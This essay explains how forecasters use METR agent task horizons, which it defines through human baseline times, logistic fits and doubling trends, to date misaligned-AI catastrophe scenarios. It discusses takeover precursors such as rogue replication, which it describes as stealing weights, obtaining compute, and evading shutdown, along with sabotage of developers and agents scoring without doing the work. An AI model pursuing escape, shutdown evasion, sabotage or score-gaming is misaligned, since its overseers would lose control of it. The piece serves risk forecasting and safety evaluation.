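# Dating AI catastrophe scenarios with agent task horizons: from required task length to arrival date

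## What a task horizon measures and how it bears on catastrophe scenarios

Task-horizon forecasting is a way of estimating when AI agents will be able to do work that now takes skilled people days, months or years. An AI agent is a model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, that works through a task on a computer independently, using software tools. Some forecasters apply the method to misaligned-AI catastrophe, meaning scenarios in which an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended and does harm on a very large scale. Before it can do such harm, the system may have to keep itself running on servers its developer does not control, or speed up AI research enough to produce a much stronger successor. Such abilities are the scenario's precursor capabilities. If one of them amounts to a task that would take a skilled person a month, forecasters can use the method to estimate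 when an agent could do that task.

METR, a nonprofit research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents' task horizons, which it calls "time horizons". An agent's task horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizon of the best agents has doubled repeatedly since 2019, so a forecaster can count how many doublings separate today's agents from the task in a catastrophe scenario. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work-week, or 40 hours. If the scenario requires a task that takes a work-month, or 167 hours, today's agents are slightly more than two doublings away, provided the task resembles those on which METR tests agents.

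### From timed people to a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task horizon measurement. To find out how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they work. For the 2025 paper, METR used more than 800 of these timed attempts, called baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). For 21 tasks, METR had no baselines and relied on its researchers' estimates.

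Each agent then attempts the same tasks, about eight times per task in the 2025 paper. METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, such as how much faster a program runs, the pass mark represents human performance. Agents sometimes get the score without doing the work, so METR searches the records for such cases, and human reviewers decide the doubtful ones.

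The last step is a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. METR fits *h* and *β* separately for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

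Take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. The formula gives:

| Human working time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 40 hours (a work-week) | 12% |
| 167 hours (a work-month) | 4% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is consistent with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues measured. The 4% in the bottom row is unreliable because it extrapolates the curve far beyond the agent's horizon. The useful figure for a forecaster is the number of times the agent's horizon has to double, 5.4, before the agent has an even chance of completing the month-long task.

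The formula also assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length, so going from three minutes to thirty is as big a step for an agent as going from thirty minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a model that allowed the relationship to curve. Difficulty hardly rose between two and thirty minutes, and rose close to linearly elsewhere. Some of the past growth in agents' horizons therefore came from a range where longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Catastrophe scenarios mostly concern tasks far longer than thirty minutes, and the assumption holds up fairly well for the long tasks in the data. No one has been able to use timed tasks to test whether it still holds for tasks that take a work-year.

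Another weakness is that the human task times are based only on successful attempts. In the 2025 paper, only 286 of the 558 baselines on the longer tasks succeeded, and the mean excludes the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account, which raised agents' horizons by 28–47%. However, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. A 47% increase or a 30% decrease is about half a doubling, which is tolerable when estimating the year a capability arrives but makes the month harder to estimate.

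### What the task sets contain

METR's original task set, TH1, from March 2025, had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97, mostly software work, ranging from one minute to thirty hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research-engineering problems, each rated at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, single-step tasks lasting one second to half a minute, to place old and weak models on the same scale, such as GPT-2 from 2019, which has a horizon of two seconds.

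In the paper's examples, a person takes three seconds to pick out the shell script from four file names and nine minutes to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with the rules worked out from examples, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies to run on a graphics processor, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up, takes eight hours. Every task in the set is self-contained and a computer can score it, which makes the tasks much cleaner than most paid work.

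In January 2026, METR expanded the set to 228 tasks, under the name TH1.1, mainly to add more long tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). About 15% of the tasks are public, so models may have seen them in training. For most models, the 50% horizon stays about the same when the public tasks are removed. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon drops by 40%, but METR traced this to high scores on RE-Bench that looked legitimate.

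TH1.1 could measure the best models for only a few months. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, and the strongest agents were failing too few tasks to fix the curve's position. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from most of a working day to more than a work-week. From May 2026, METR's chart carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

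The current task set, TH2, is part of METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes far longer tasks than the old set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One new task asks a model to design an AI evaluation that METR's staff could use; the staff judged none of the results useful. TH2 brings the measured range much closer to the length needed to date a month-long scenario task. But most of its human times are estimates, as Faisal notes, so the long end of the scale now depends more on judgement than on measured times.

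### What a horizon is not

Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to the opening example in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR paper's authors. Those hours measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent can work unattended. METR makes this point in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A scenario task that would take a person a month may therefore take an agent days or less, once the agent can do it at all.

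The 50% is an average across tasks of a given length, so an agent's odds on any one of them can be far from even. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on roughly a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If a scenario depends on one particular task, a forecaster mostly cannot tell from the 50% figure which group that task belongs to, and if the agent always fails at it, retrying will not help.

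An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day's work in any office. The most popular misreading of horizons is about jobs, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart online as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR bases its task lengths on people who are as new to the project as a freelance contractor, and an experienced employee does familiar work much faster. The tasks also come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an agent could manage a week of programming and still fail at other work that takes a person minutes. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

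A long task, in METR's sense, is one like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault and the next step depends on what the worker has already tried. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### Where the idea came from

Forecasters were using task length before anyone had measured it in agents. "Horizon length" was central to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, but there it meant roughly how much experience a model needs in training to show whether a change made it better or worse. Nobody could read this directly from an existing model. Long horizons made training more expensive, so Cotra's forecast depended on when developers could afford the computation.

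In 2023, Richard Ngo proposed "t-AGI", which defines levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by how much time people are given for a task. A one-month AGI, for example, outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month of working time for the task. Ngo argued that such a system would necessarily exceed people at writing large applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. His proposal gave forecasters milestones in human time but no way to find out which one a model had reached. Kwa and colleagues, who credit Ngo with the proposal, supplied a way to do so in March 2025.

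They also adopted the month as their landmark, partly because of Ngo's argument and partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an agent with that horizon might pick up the context of a workplace as a new colleague does. They wrote that they could not rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, could cause catastrophic harm. In the same paper, they gave the main caution about using the chart this way, which is that a one-month horizon on software tasks is not one-month AGI. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has nevertheless called METR's work "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer reports. Even if that is right, a forecaster still has to argue separately that the work inside a given catastrophe is enough like the work METR tested.

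To date a scenario, the forecaster first chooses the tasks it requires and decides where each one ends. The next step is to estimate how long skilled people would need for those tasks and compare the estimate with published thresholds for automating AI research. This gives a required horizon, and extrapolating the doubling trend gives the date when agents would reach it. The forecaster then adjusts that date for the success rate the scenario requires, for work messier than METR's tasks, and for work outside software. The final step is to add waiting time that a faster worker cannot shorten, such as the time experiments take to run.

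## Choosing the tasks to date and deciding where one task ends

A forecaster can try to date the whole catastrophe or only a capability that has to arrive before it. The essay *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* tries to date the whole catastrophe, which it defines as an event at least as bad as the death of 100 million people, excluding cases in which people misuse AI. Its author guesses that causing one would take decades or even centuries of skilled human labour, but the calculation uses a deliberately low figure of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The best agents had a horizon of about two hours when the essay was written, so reaching 2,000 hours would take a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. At two doublings a year, that would take about five years.

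Nobody has a list of the work such a scenario involves, so the total is a guess. If the true total were a century of labour instead of a year, the same calculation would add 6.6 doublings, or more than three years. The author also concedes that matching horizons to dangerous capabilities may be unsound.

### METR's two precursors

METR asks instead about abilities that would make an AI takeover much more plausible, a takeover being an event in which AI systems disempower the world's governments. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR defined two such precursors:

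- **AI R&D automation:** AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be with no AI assistance, or otherwise cause a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at a growing pace.
- **Rogue replication:** AI systems can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can evade attempts to shut those resources down.

METR chose precursors because the abilities needed for takeover itself seemed far off. It thinks the risk of takeover is probably low while AI systems have neither precursor, though it accepts that there may be routes to takeover it has not covered. The date of a precursor is therefore roughly the earliest date for the scenario, and doesn't include time for any work the AI would still have to do.

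The need for human review makes the tenfold threshold hard to reach. METR reasons that, in at least some areas, checking and correcting AI-written code in detail takes a person more than 10% of the time it would take to write it. For code that would take a programmer ten hours to write, checking the AI's version would take over an hour, so the speed-up would stay below ten even if the AI wrote the code instantly. Reaching the threshold therefore requires agents that do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight. For rogue replication, METR expects reliability to be the difficulty, because the agent would be working against people trying to detect and stop it.

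Researchers can also watch for the first precursor directly, without using task length. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this for one company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the gain. This twofold figure is not directly comparable to METR's tenfold threshold, because the figure describes the pace of progress and the threshold describes the speed of researchers. Outsiders can check the estimate only to a limited extent, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

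Rogue replication is easier to break into parts. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides it into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), installing the model on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access over a long period. If a scenario requires all four, the forecaster should date each one and use the latest date. A scenario in which the weights have already leaked would require only the other three.

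METR also considered a third route, in which AI systems sabotage the work of the company that develops them. It had assessed this risk for GPT-5, but left general sabotage out of the November 2025 evaluation because deciding which kinds to include was hard and a convincing assessment might require much closer collaboration with the developer. Sabotage could mean spoiling one experiment or weakening safety work for years, and these tasks have very different lengths. A forecaster cannot estimate the task's length until someone specifies the act and its result. A forecast based on the two precursors can therefore give too late a date if sabotage alone would be enough.

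### Total work and the longest task

After choosing a precursor, a forecaster still has to decide how much of it counts as one task. A commenter on *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* points out that writing a billion words of fiction would take a person more than a year, yet AI systems can already do it. The commenter accepts that a catastrophe would take more than a year of labour, but doubts that any single part of it has to. On this view, the length that matters is that of the longest part that can't be broken up, which the commenter calls the "irreducible time horizon". A scenario could involve thousands of person-years of work and still contain no indivisible task longer than a few weeks.

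METR likewise counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task. It applies this rule when people could trivially split the work into independent pieces, as they could with searching ten million words of text but not with debugging a complex system.

Most large projects lie between these cases. Their parts depend on one another, so they are not independent in METR's sense, but one worker can often hand a part to the next with written instructions. The forecast depends heavily on how far the forecaster thinks a project can be divided this way.

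Take an invented project: a research group wants a new system for testing its AI models, and one skilled person would need 2,000 hours to build it. If one worker has to carry the whole design from beginning to end, the required horizon is 2,000 hours. Suppose instead that ten specialists can divide the work, with one writing the test questions, another building the software that runs them, a third handling the statistics and so on. If each part takes 200 hours, the required horizon falls to 200. Finally, suppose each specialist's part consists of ten steps of 20 hours, and every step has a written specification and a test that it must pass before the next begins. The required horizon is now 20 hours. Starting from the work-week horizon that Faisal gives for recent models, the three versions compare as follows:

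| How the group divides the project | Pieces | Required horizon | Doublings needed from 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker does everything | 1 | 2,000 hours | 5.6 |
| Ten specialists | 10 | 200 hours | 2.3 |
| Checked steps | 100 | 20 hours | None |

The total work is 2,000 hours in every row. The first and last rows differ by 6.6 doublings, which takes between three and four years at METR's (2026) long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months. The choice of unit can therefore move the date more than a large error in the estimate of total hours.

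The bottom row is also too optimistic, because it leaves out the work of dividing the project. Someone has to write 100 specifications that fit together, notice when a result in one part spoils the plan for another, and assemble the pieces. If that takes one person 120 hours, and they have to keep the whole design in mind throughout, the longest task is 120 hours and agents are 1.6 doublings short of that.

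### What limits splitting

The first limit is shared context. A single agent can draw on everything it has seen, while agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving both the same total computing budget. In a Minecraft planning task where each action depends on the previous one, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. A single agent could make an object in three moves: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the stock, although neither job was needed, and spent its budget on messages.

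Splitting software work between agents similarly lowers success when the pieces have to fit together. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote 155 pairs of programming requests that touch the same code. In some pairs, the two results have to share an interface, such as a function that returns data in the form another function expects. In others, the obvious solutions clash, as when one request asks for sorting that ignores capitalization, another asks for descending order, and both require changes to the same line. One agent running Claude Opus 4.8, given both requests, satisfied both in 86% of the shared-interface pairs and 62% of the clashing pairs. When two agents worked at the same time, each given one request and unaware of the other, both requests were satisfied in 57% and 16% of pairs, respectively.

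Telling the agents about each other did not help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually wrote about the right things, but they read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then did not follow it. In the invented project, such failures would occur wherever two specialists' parts meet.

Errors can also surface late, after other work has come to depend on them. Liang (2026) calculates in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that a project with 100 steps, each independently correct 99% of the time, comes out entirely correct 36.6% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 0.6%. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch between checks at 80% or more, someone has to check the work at least every 22 steps at the 99% rate and every four at the 95% rate. Liang's model covers people directing agents and explicitly excludes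 an AI that pursues its own goals, but errors compound in the same way whoever checks the work.

A check after every step stops this only if the test catches the error, and some errors don't belong to any single step. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) gave each of eight agents one step of an invoice calculation. All ten attempts failed over whether to round the figures at each step or once at the end. The agents discussed rounding in every attempt but never settled it, because the rule lay between two agents' steps and neither agent was responsible for it.

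Kim and colleagues measured how much extra computation such coordination failures cause. By this measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked without a central check and 4.4-fold when a coordinating agent reviewed their results. But the teams' rate of wrong final answers was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

Coordination also takes work. Ten specialists form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950. In the 1,902 team runs that Destefanis and Aste recorded, the number of messages at first grew almost with the square of the number of agents, largely because agents introduced themselves at the start. Growth levelled off in the largest teams, of up to 16 agents, as they began addressing messages to everyone. Shared files cut the text that eight-agent teams produced by about 42% on a task with heavy messaging, but added overhead on a task where files already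 carried the information. Naming one agent as coordinator did not reliably help. The extra work created by splitting a task therefore depends heavily on the task, so a forecaster cannot apply one standard discount for it.

### The case for teams of agents

One argument that single-agent horizons are too pessimistic is that humans complete projects of thousands of person-years, though few individuals ever carry a single task for a year without help. The reply to the breakthrough essay suggests that the first AI systems with a reliable one-month horizon may be no more limited by task length than humans are, and allows a small chance that one week would be enough. If one month is enough, the 2,000-hour requirement is more than ten times too high.

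Teams do bring large gains when the work divides naturally. Kim and colleagues found that the average score on financial analysis rose from 35% to 63% when a coordinating agent assigned news, company filings and business operations to separate agents. Their statistical analysis also suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. If so, any gains from teamwork would fall mainly on tasks near or beyond a single agent's 50% horizon, which are the tasks a forecaster is trying to date. Mediratta and colleagues add that large groups of agents with a common goal have worked on finding mathematical proofs, where a computer can check each piece.

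The poor results for teams may also overstate how hard teamwork would be in a catastrophe scenario. Mediratta and colleagues deliberately studied agents that serve different people and start out unaware of one another, whereas copies of one misaligned system might share a goal and a plan. Kim and colleagues held the computing budget fixed, and an AI with plenty of computing power could exchange more messages and do more checking. Models have also improved. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation between coding agents, found that pairs succeeded 25% of the time, around 50% less often than one agent building both features. Those agents ran on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were more than a year old by December 2026.

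None of these experiments involved a project that would take a person months, so they cannot show how long a project a team of agents with 40-hour horizons could complete. The strongest support for splitting projects into small steps comes from cases with good automatic checks. When Mediratta and colleagues let a single agent debug its work against the tests, its success rose to 100% on the shared-interface pairs and 98% on the clashing ones. Even with such checks, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would probably fail at some 20-hour steps on every attempt, as GPT-5 does on many tasks near its own horizon. The project would then stall unless the agent found another way to divide those steps.

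Treating a year of work as one task is also a problem, because all the tasks in METR's set at the start of 2026 were self-contained, while most human work that lasts months requires collaboration. According to METR, none of the tests includes repeated exchanges with a human, so they cannot show whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets normal feedback from a manager, or only one who works entirely alone.

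A forecaster can reasonably count two pieces of a scenario as separate tasks if one worker could start the second from written instructions and a test could show whether the first was right. Everything else, including planning and assembly, should count at the full time one person would need to complete it. By that standard, the invented project requires 120 hours if all 100 tests are sound, and 200 hours or more if the specialists' work cannot be divided further.

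## Estimating how long the tasks would take people

The hours in the invented testing project, including the 120 for planning and assembly, were assumed. For real scenario tasks, the forecaster has to estimate how long skilled people would need. An estimate that is twice the true length adds one doubling to the forecast, or six to seven months at METR's long-run rate. An estimate that is ten times the true length adds 3.3 doublings, or 20 to 23 months.

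### Timing people on a similar task

The most direct method is to hire skilled people and time them. This would be unethical for most of the tasks in a catastrophe, so the forecaster needs a harmless substitute that requires the same skills. For a scenario in which an AI installs itself on new computers, the forecaster could time people setting up a large model on unfamiliar servers with the owner's permission.

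METR's baselines show how to time people well. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and that METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Contractors earned bonuses for finishing and for being faster than other contractors. These payments affected the results, because a contractor who was stuck could earn more by guessing or by giving up and starting another task. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon for the contractors, as they do for agents, and got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because many people failed for reasons that would not affect an agent, such as boredom.

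Some tasks have no natural end, such as making a program as fast as possible. For these, RE-Bench gives people a fixed eight hours and uses their average score as the pass mark. A forecaster could do the same for a task such as staying undetected on a test network, but would then have to decide how good a result the scenario requires.

A substitute should also be about as long as the real task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that, on tasks of five to fifteen minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Timing a ten-minute sample and multiplying by 100 would multiply this overhead too, and would miss any difficulties that only appear in long projects. But long substitutes cost a lot. METR calls writing and baselining even its much shorter tasks "super expensive" and says it did only as much as a robust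 result required.

### Asking someone who knows the work

When METR has no usable timings for a task, its researchers estimate the length, sometimes after consulting an expert. They look at how long staff took when checking the task and at baselines for similar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 have lengths estimated this way.

METR tested such estimates on tasks that people later completed under timed conditions. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, while 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of about three. Asking an expert is therefore almost as accurate as timing one person. Averaging the times of several people is much more accurate, because their individual differences partly cancel out. With the spread METR found, the average of four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.65 of the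 true length 80% of the time.

Estimates for scenario tasks are probably less accurate than METR's. METR's researchers knew their tasks well and had similar ones for comparison, and METR could only check estimates for tasks that somebody finished. No task in TH1.1 is longer than 30 hours. An expert estimating a six-month project has much less information to work from, and asking several experts won't help much if they all make the same wrong assumption.

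Language models can produce estimates more cheaply. *WeirdML Time Horizons* calculates horizons from a separate machine learning benchmark, using task lengths that language models estimated. Its data run from June 2023 to February 2026, and a single curve fits them very well. The close fit does not show that the estimated lengths are right, because the curve would fit equally well if the models had overestimated every task by the same factor.

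Freelance prices are another possible basis for estimating how many hours a task takes. However, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of about 1,400 paid freelance programming jobs. METR finds this puzzling, because price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours. Until someone explains the result, forecasters cannot assume that hours estimated from prices predict what agents can do.

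### Adding up the parts

Estimating each step separately is often easier than estimating the whole task. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours in total to complete the 32 steps of its simulated attack on a corporate network. When it tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, the best single run completed 22 steps, which would take an expert roughly six of the 14 hours.

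That run completed 69% of the steps but only 43% of the work, measured in expert time. The 22 steps it completed would take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the ten it did not complete would take about 48 minutes each. A forecaster who counted steps would have thought the agent was much closer to finishing than it was. The six hours of work it completed are also not a 50% horizon, because they come from the best of several attempts.

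Adding up estimates for the parts of a task tends to give too low a total. Suppose a forecaster estimates ten hours for each of ten parts, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, with the fourfold spread that METR found. A part that takes four times as long as expected adds 30 hours, while one that takes a quarter of the time saves only 7.5. If the errors are independent, the expected total is about 170 hours instead of 100, and the actual total will be between roughly 100 and 270 hours four times out of five.

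A forecaster who is too optimistic about one part is probably too optimistic about the others, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling out, as independent errors would. The list of parts may also leave out a step, especially if no one has carried out the project before.

### Comparing with past projects

The time spent on a completed project includes steps that a list leaves out, such as dead ends, repairs and meetings. If six engineers took nine months to build something comparable to the scenario task, they worked at most about 9,000 hours (6 engineers × 9 months × 167 hours a month).

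The engineers may also have worked on other things. If this project took half their time, the total falls to 4,500 hours. They may have spent some of the nine months waiting, which counts as calendar time rather than working time.

Because the required horizon depends on the longest task that one worker has to complete, the project's duration can be more useful than its total hours. The project lasted nine months, so no engineer can have spent more than about 1,500 hours on any one part, and the longest part may have taken far less.

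The comparison can also mislead because forecasters mostly hear about projects that succeeded. If ten groups tried to build the system and one managed it in nine months, nine months is weak evidence of how long a typical skilled group would need.

Past projects are most useful for checking an estimate made by adding up the time each part of a task would take. If the parts add up to 300 hours but similar projects took thousands, the forecaster should look for missing steps before using the lower figure.

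### Whose hours to count

The estimate has to use the same measure of task length as the trend. METR measures a task's length by the hours it takes low-context workers, who are new to the project. If the forecaster counts the hours of someone who already knows the project, the required horizon will be too short and the date too early.

Kwa and colleagues measured how large the difference can be. They took real problems from one of METR's own code repositories and timed both the maintainers, who knew the code, and outside contractors. Four problems have times for both:

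| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16.2 | 76 minutes |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 13.8 | 64 minutes |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 88 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues summarise the ratio as 5 to 18. The gap for issue 8 should be larger, because the maintainers could not accept the contractor's solution without changes.

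Three AI agents, running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, attempted the same problems. Their success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. For example, a maintainer resolved Issue 11 in five minutes by adding simple comments to ten files, but no agent fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. The test covered only early agents and very few problems, but it is the main evidence that the contractors' times are the right ones to use.

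Suppose a maintainer estimates that a scenario task takes 20 hours. If the 5-to-18-fold ratio applies, the required horizon is 100 to 360 hours. This adjustment adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 16 to 29 months at METR's long-run rate.

This correction may be much too large for long tasks. In the table, the ratio varies more than threefold, while the extra time stays between 64 and 93 minutes. The contractors may have needed a little over an hour to learn the code, however long the repair took. In that case, a newcomer would need about 21.5 hours for the maintainer's 20-hour task. The true figure is probably between these extremes, because bigger tasks usually require understanding more of the project. Over several months, a newcomer would also become an insider. Nobody has timed insiders and newcomers on such a long task.

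A mismatch can distort the trend as well as the required horizon. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems whose time estimates assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates were too short for contractors, particularly on the easiest problems. The short estimates lower the horizons of weaker models more than those of stronger ones, so progress looks faster than it was. The doubling time with these estimates was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

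The size of the correction depends on the scenario. An AI that spreads through strangers' computer systems would be working in places unfamiliar to most experts too, so an expert's estimate may need little correction. For automating AI research, the developer's own engineers are the natural people to ask. Their estimates need correcting upwards, both because they know the code and because METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors even without that advantage.

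Task length estimates also depend on whether people can use AI tools. People finish sooner with AI help, so the same task gets a shorter length and the same agent a lower horizon. The people who set the pass marks for RE-Bench could use language models, whereas *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates how long a median AI researcher would take without AI assistance.

The forecaster can avoid most of these mismatches by asking experts to estimate someone else's time. For example, the forecaster could ask how long the task would take a professional with five years' experience who has never seen the system and is working as fast as possible from written instructions.

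### How wrong the measured lengths could be

The forecaster also needs to know how accurate METR's own task lengths are, since the agents' current horizon depends on them. These lengths are least reliable for long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the announcement of that task set, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have human baselines, and the rest have estimated times. In the original set, six of the 14 such tasks had baselines. METR also revised the human times of 26 tasks when it assembled the new set.

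Two known biases affect the length estimates for the longest tasks, in opposite directions. When estimates are noisy, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length somebody overestimated, and METR thinks it has overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks for this reason. As a rough test, it capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Kwa and colleagues, however, expect the lengths of longer tasks to be underestimated because METR's averages leave out failed attempts. On many of these tasks, more than half of the attempts failed, and the people who succeeded were probably the faster ones.

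METR notes that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make task lengths about 25% longer. A forecaster who times people on a substitute task should therefore use the geometric mean of the successful attempts, as METR does.

In a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to see how much these problems matter. METR treats each task's length as exactly known. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty from small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and tasks where no timed person succeeded, and included it in the estimates of the horizons and the doubling time. This widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

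A systematic error would matter more. If METR's contractors were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, agents' horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or seven to eight months. The error remains if the required hours come from another source, such as the staff records of a past project, but it cancels out if the forecaster times the same kind of people on the scenario task, because the required horizon will then be wrong by the same factor.

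The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so an error that makes the longest tasks look twice as long as they are adds only one doubling to the 13. Such an error matters more over a shorter period. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that a systematic error in the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025 (METR includes this among its caveats).

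METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the doubling time. If so, they would have finished sooner than a typical contractor, the long tasks would look too short, and agents' horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without data on who attempted which task, and has asked METR to provide it.

### Tasks no person has completed

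METR's original set included only tasks that at least one person had completed. Many tasks in the catastrophe scenarios don't meet that condition. For example, no one has kept an AI system running for months while its developer tried to shut it down, so there is no record of how long that takes a person.

If the parts of such a task are familiar, the forecaster can still estimate how long each part would take and add up the times. If people have tried the whole task and failed, the hours they spent give a rough minimum. For example, if three skilled people each spent 100 hours without success, the task probably takes more than 100 hours. But the minimum is wrong if they lacked knowledge that someone else has, which may be the case.

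Some tasks depend on an idea that most people would never have, however long they worked. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's method, raises this problem. Its author cannot think of a meaningful sense in which a "time horizon" describes what made Isaac Newton or James Watt so productive.

The same difficulty can arise with an AI system. Suppose experts spend two years reviewing a new method for signing digital documents and find no serious weakness, but an AI model then finds one in 60 hours.

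It is hard to estimate how long this task would take a person. The experts had two years to find the weakness and did not, which suggests that it would take far more than 300 hours. A forecaster might get that figure by multiplying the model's 60 hours by five, since agents usually work several times faster than people. The reviewers' total hours would give a minimum only if someone knew how many hours they worked and whether they were looking for this kind of weakness. An expert who already knew the idea behind the discovery might reproduce it quickly, but that would be a different task. METR measures how long a skilled contractor takes to succeed, and most contractors might never find such a weakness.

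When a scenario depends on an idea of this kind, it is better not to estimate the task's length in hours and to say that the method cannot date it. If a forecaster used an enormous estimate, such as 50 work-years, the trend would put the capability many years away, although in this example a model already has it. A single success would not show how often the model could do something similar, but it would show that the model could do a task at which years of human review had failed.

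### A range for one task

The time needed for planning and assembly in the invented testing project is easier to estimate, because people regularly do similar work. Suppose the forecaster asks the head of the research group, who says it would take six working days, or 48 hours.

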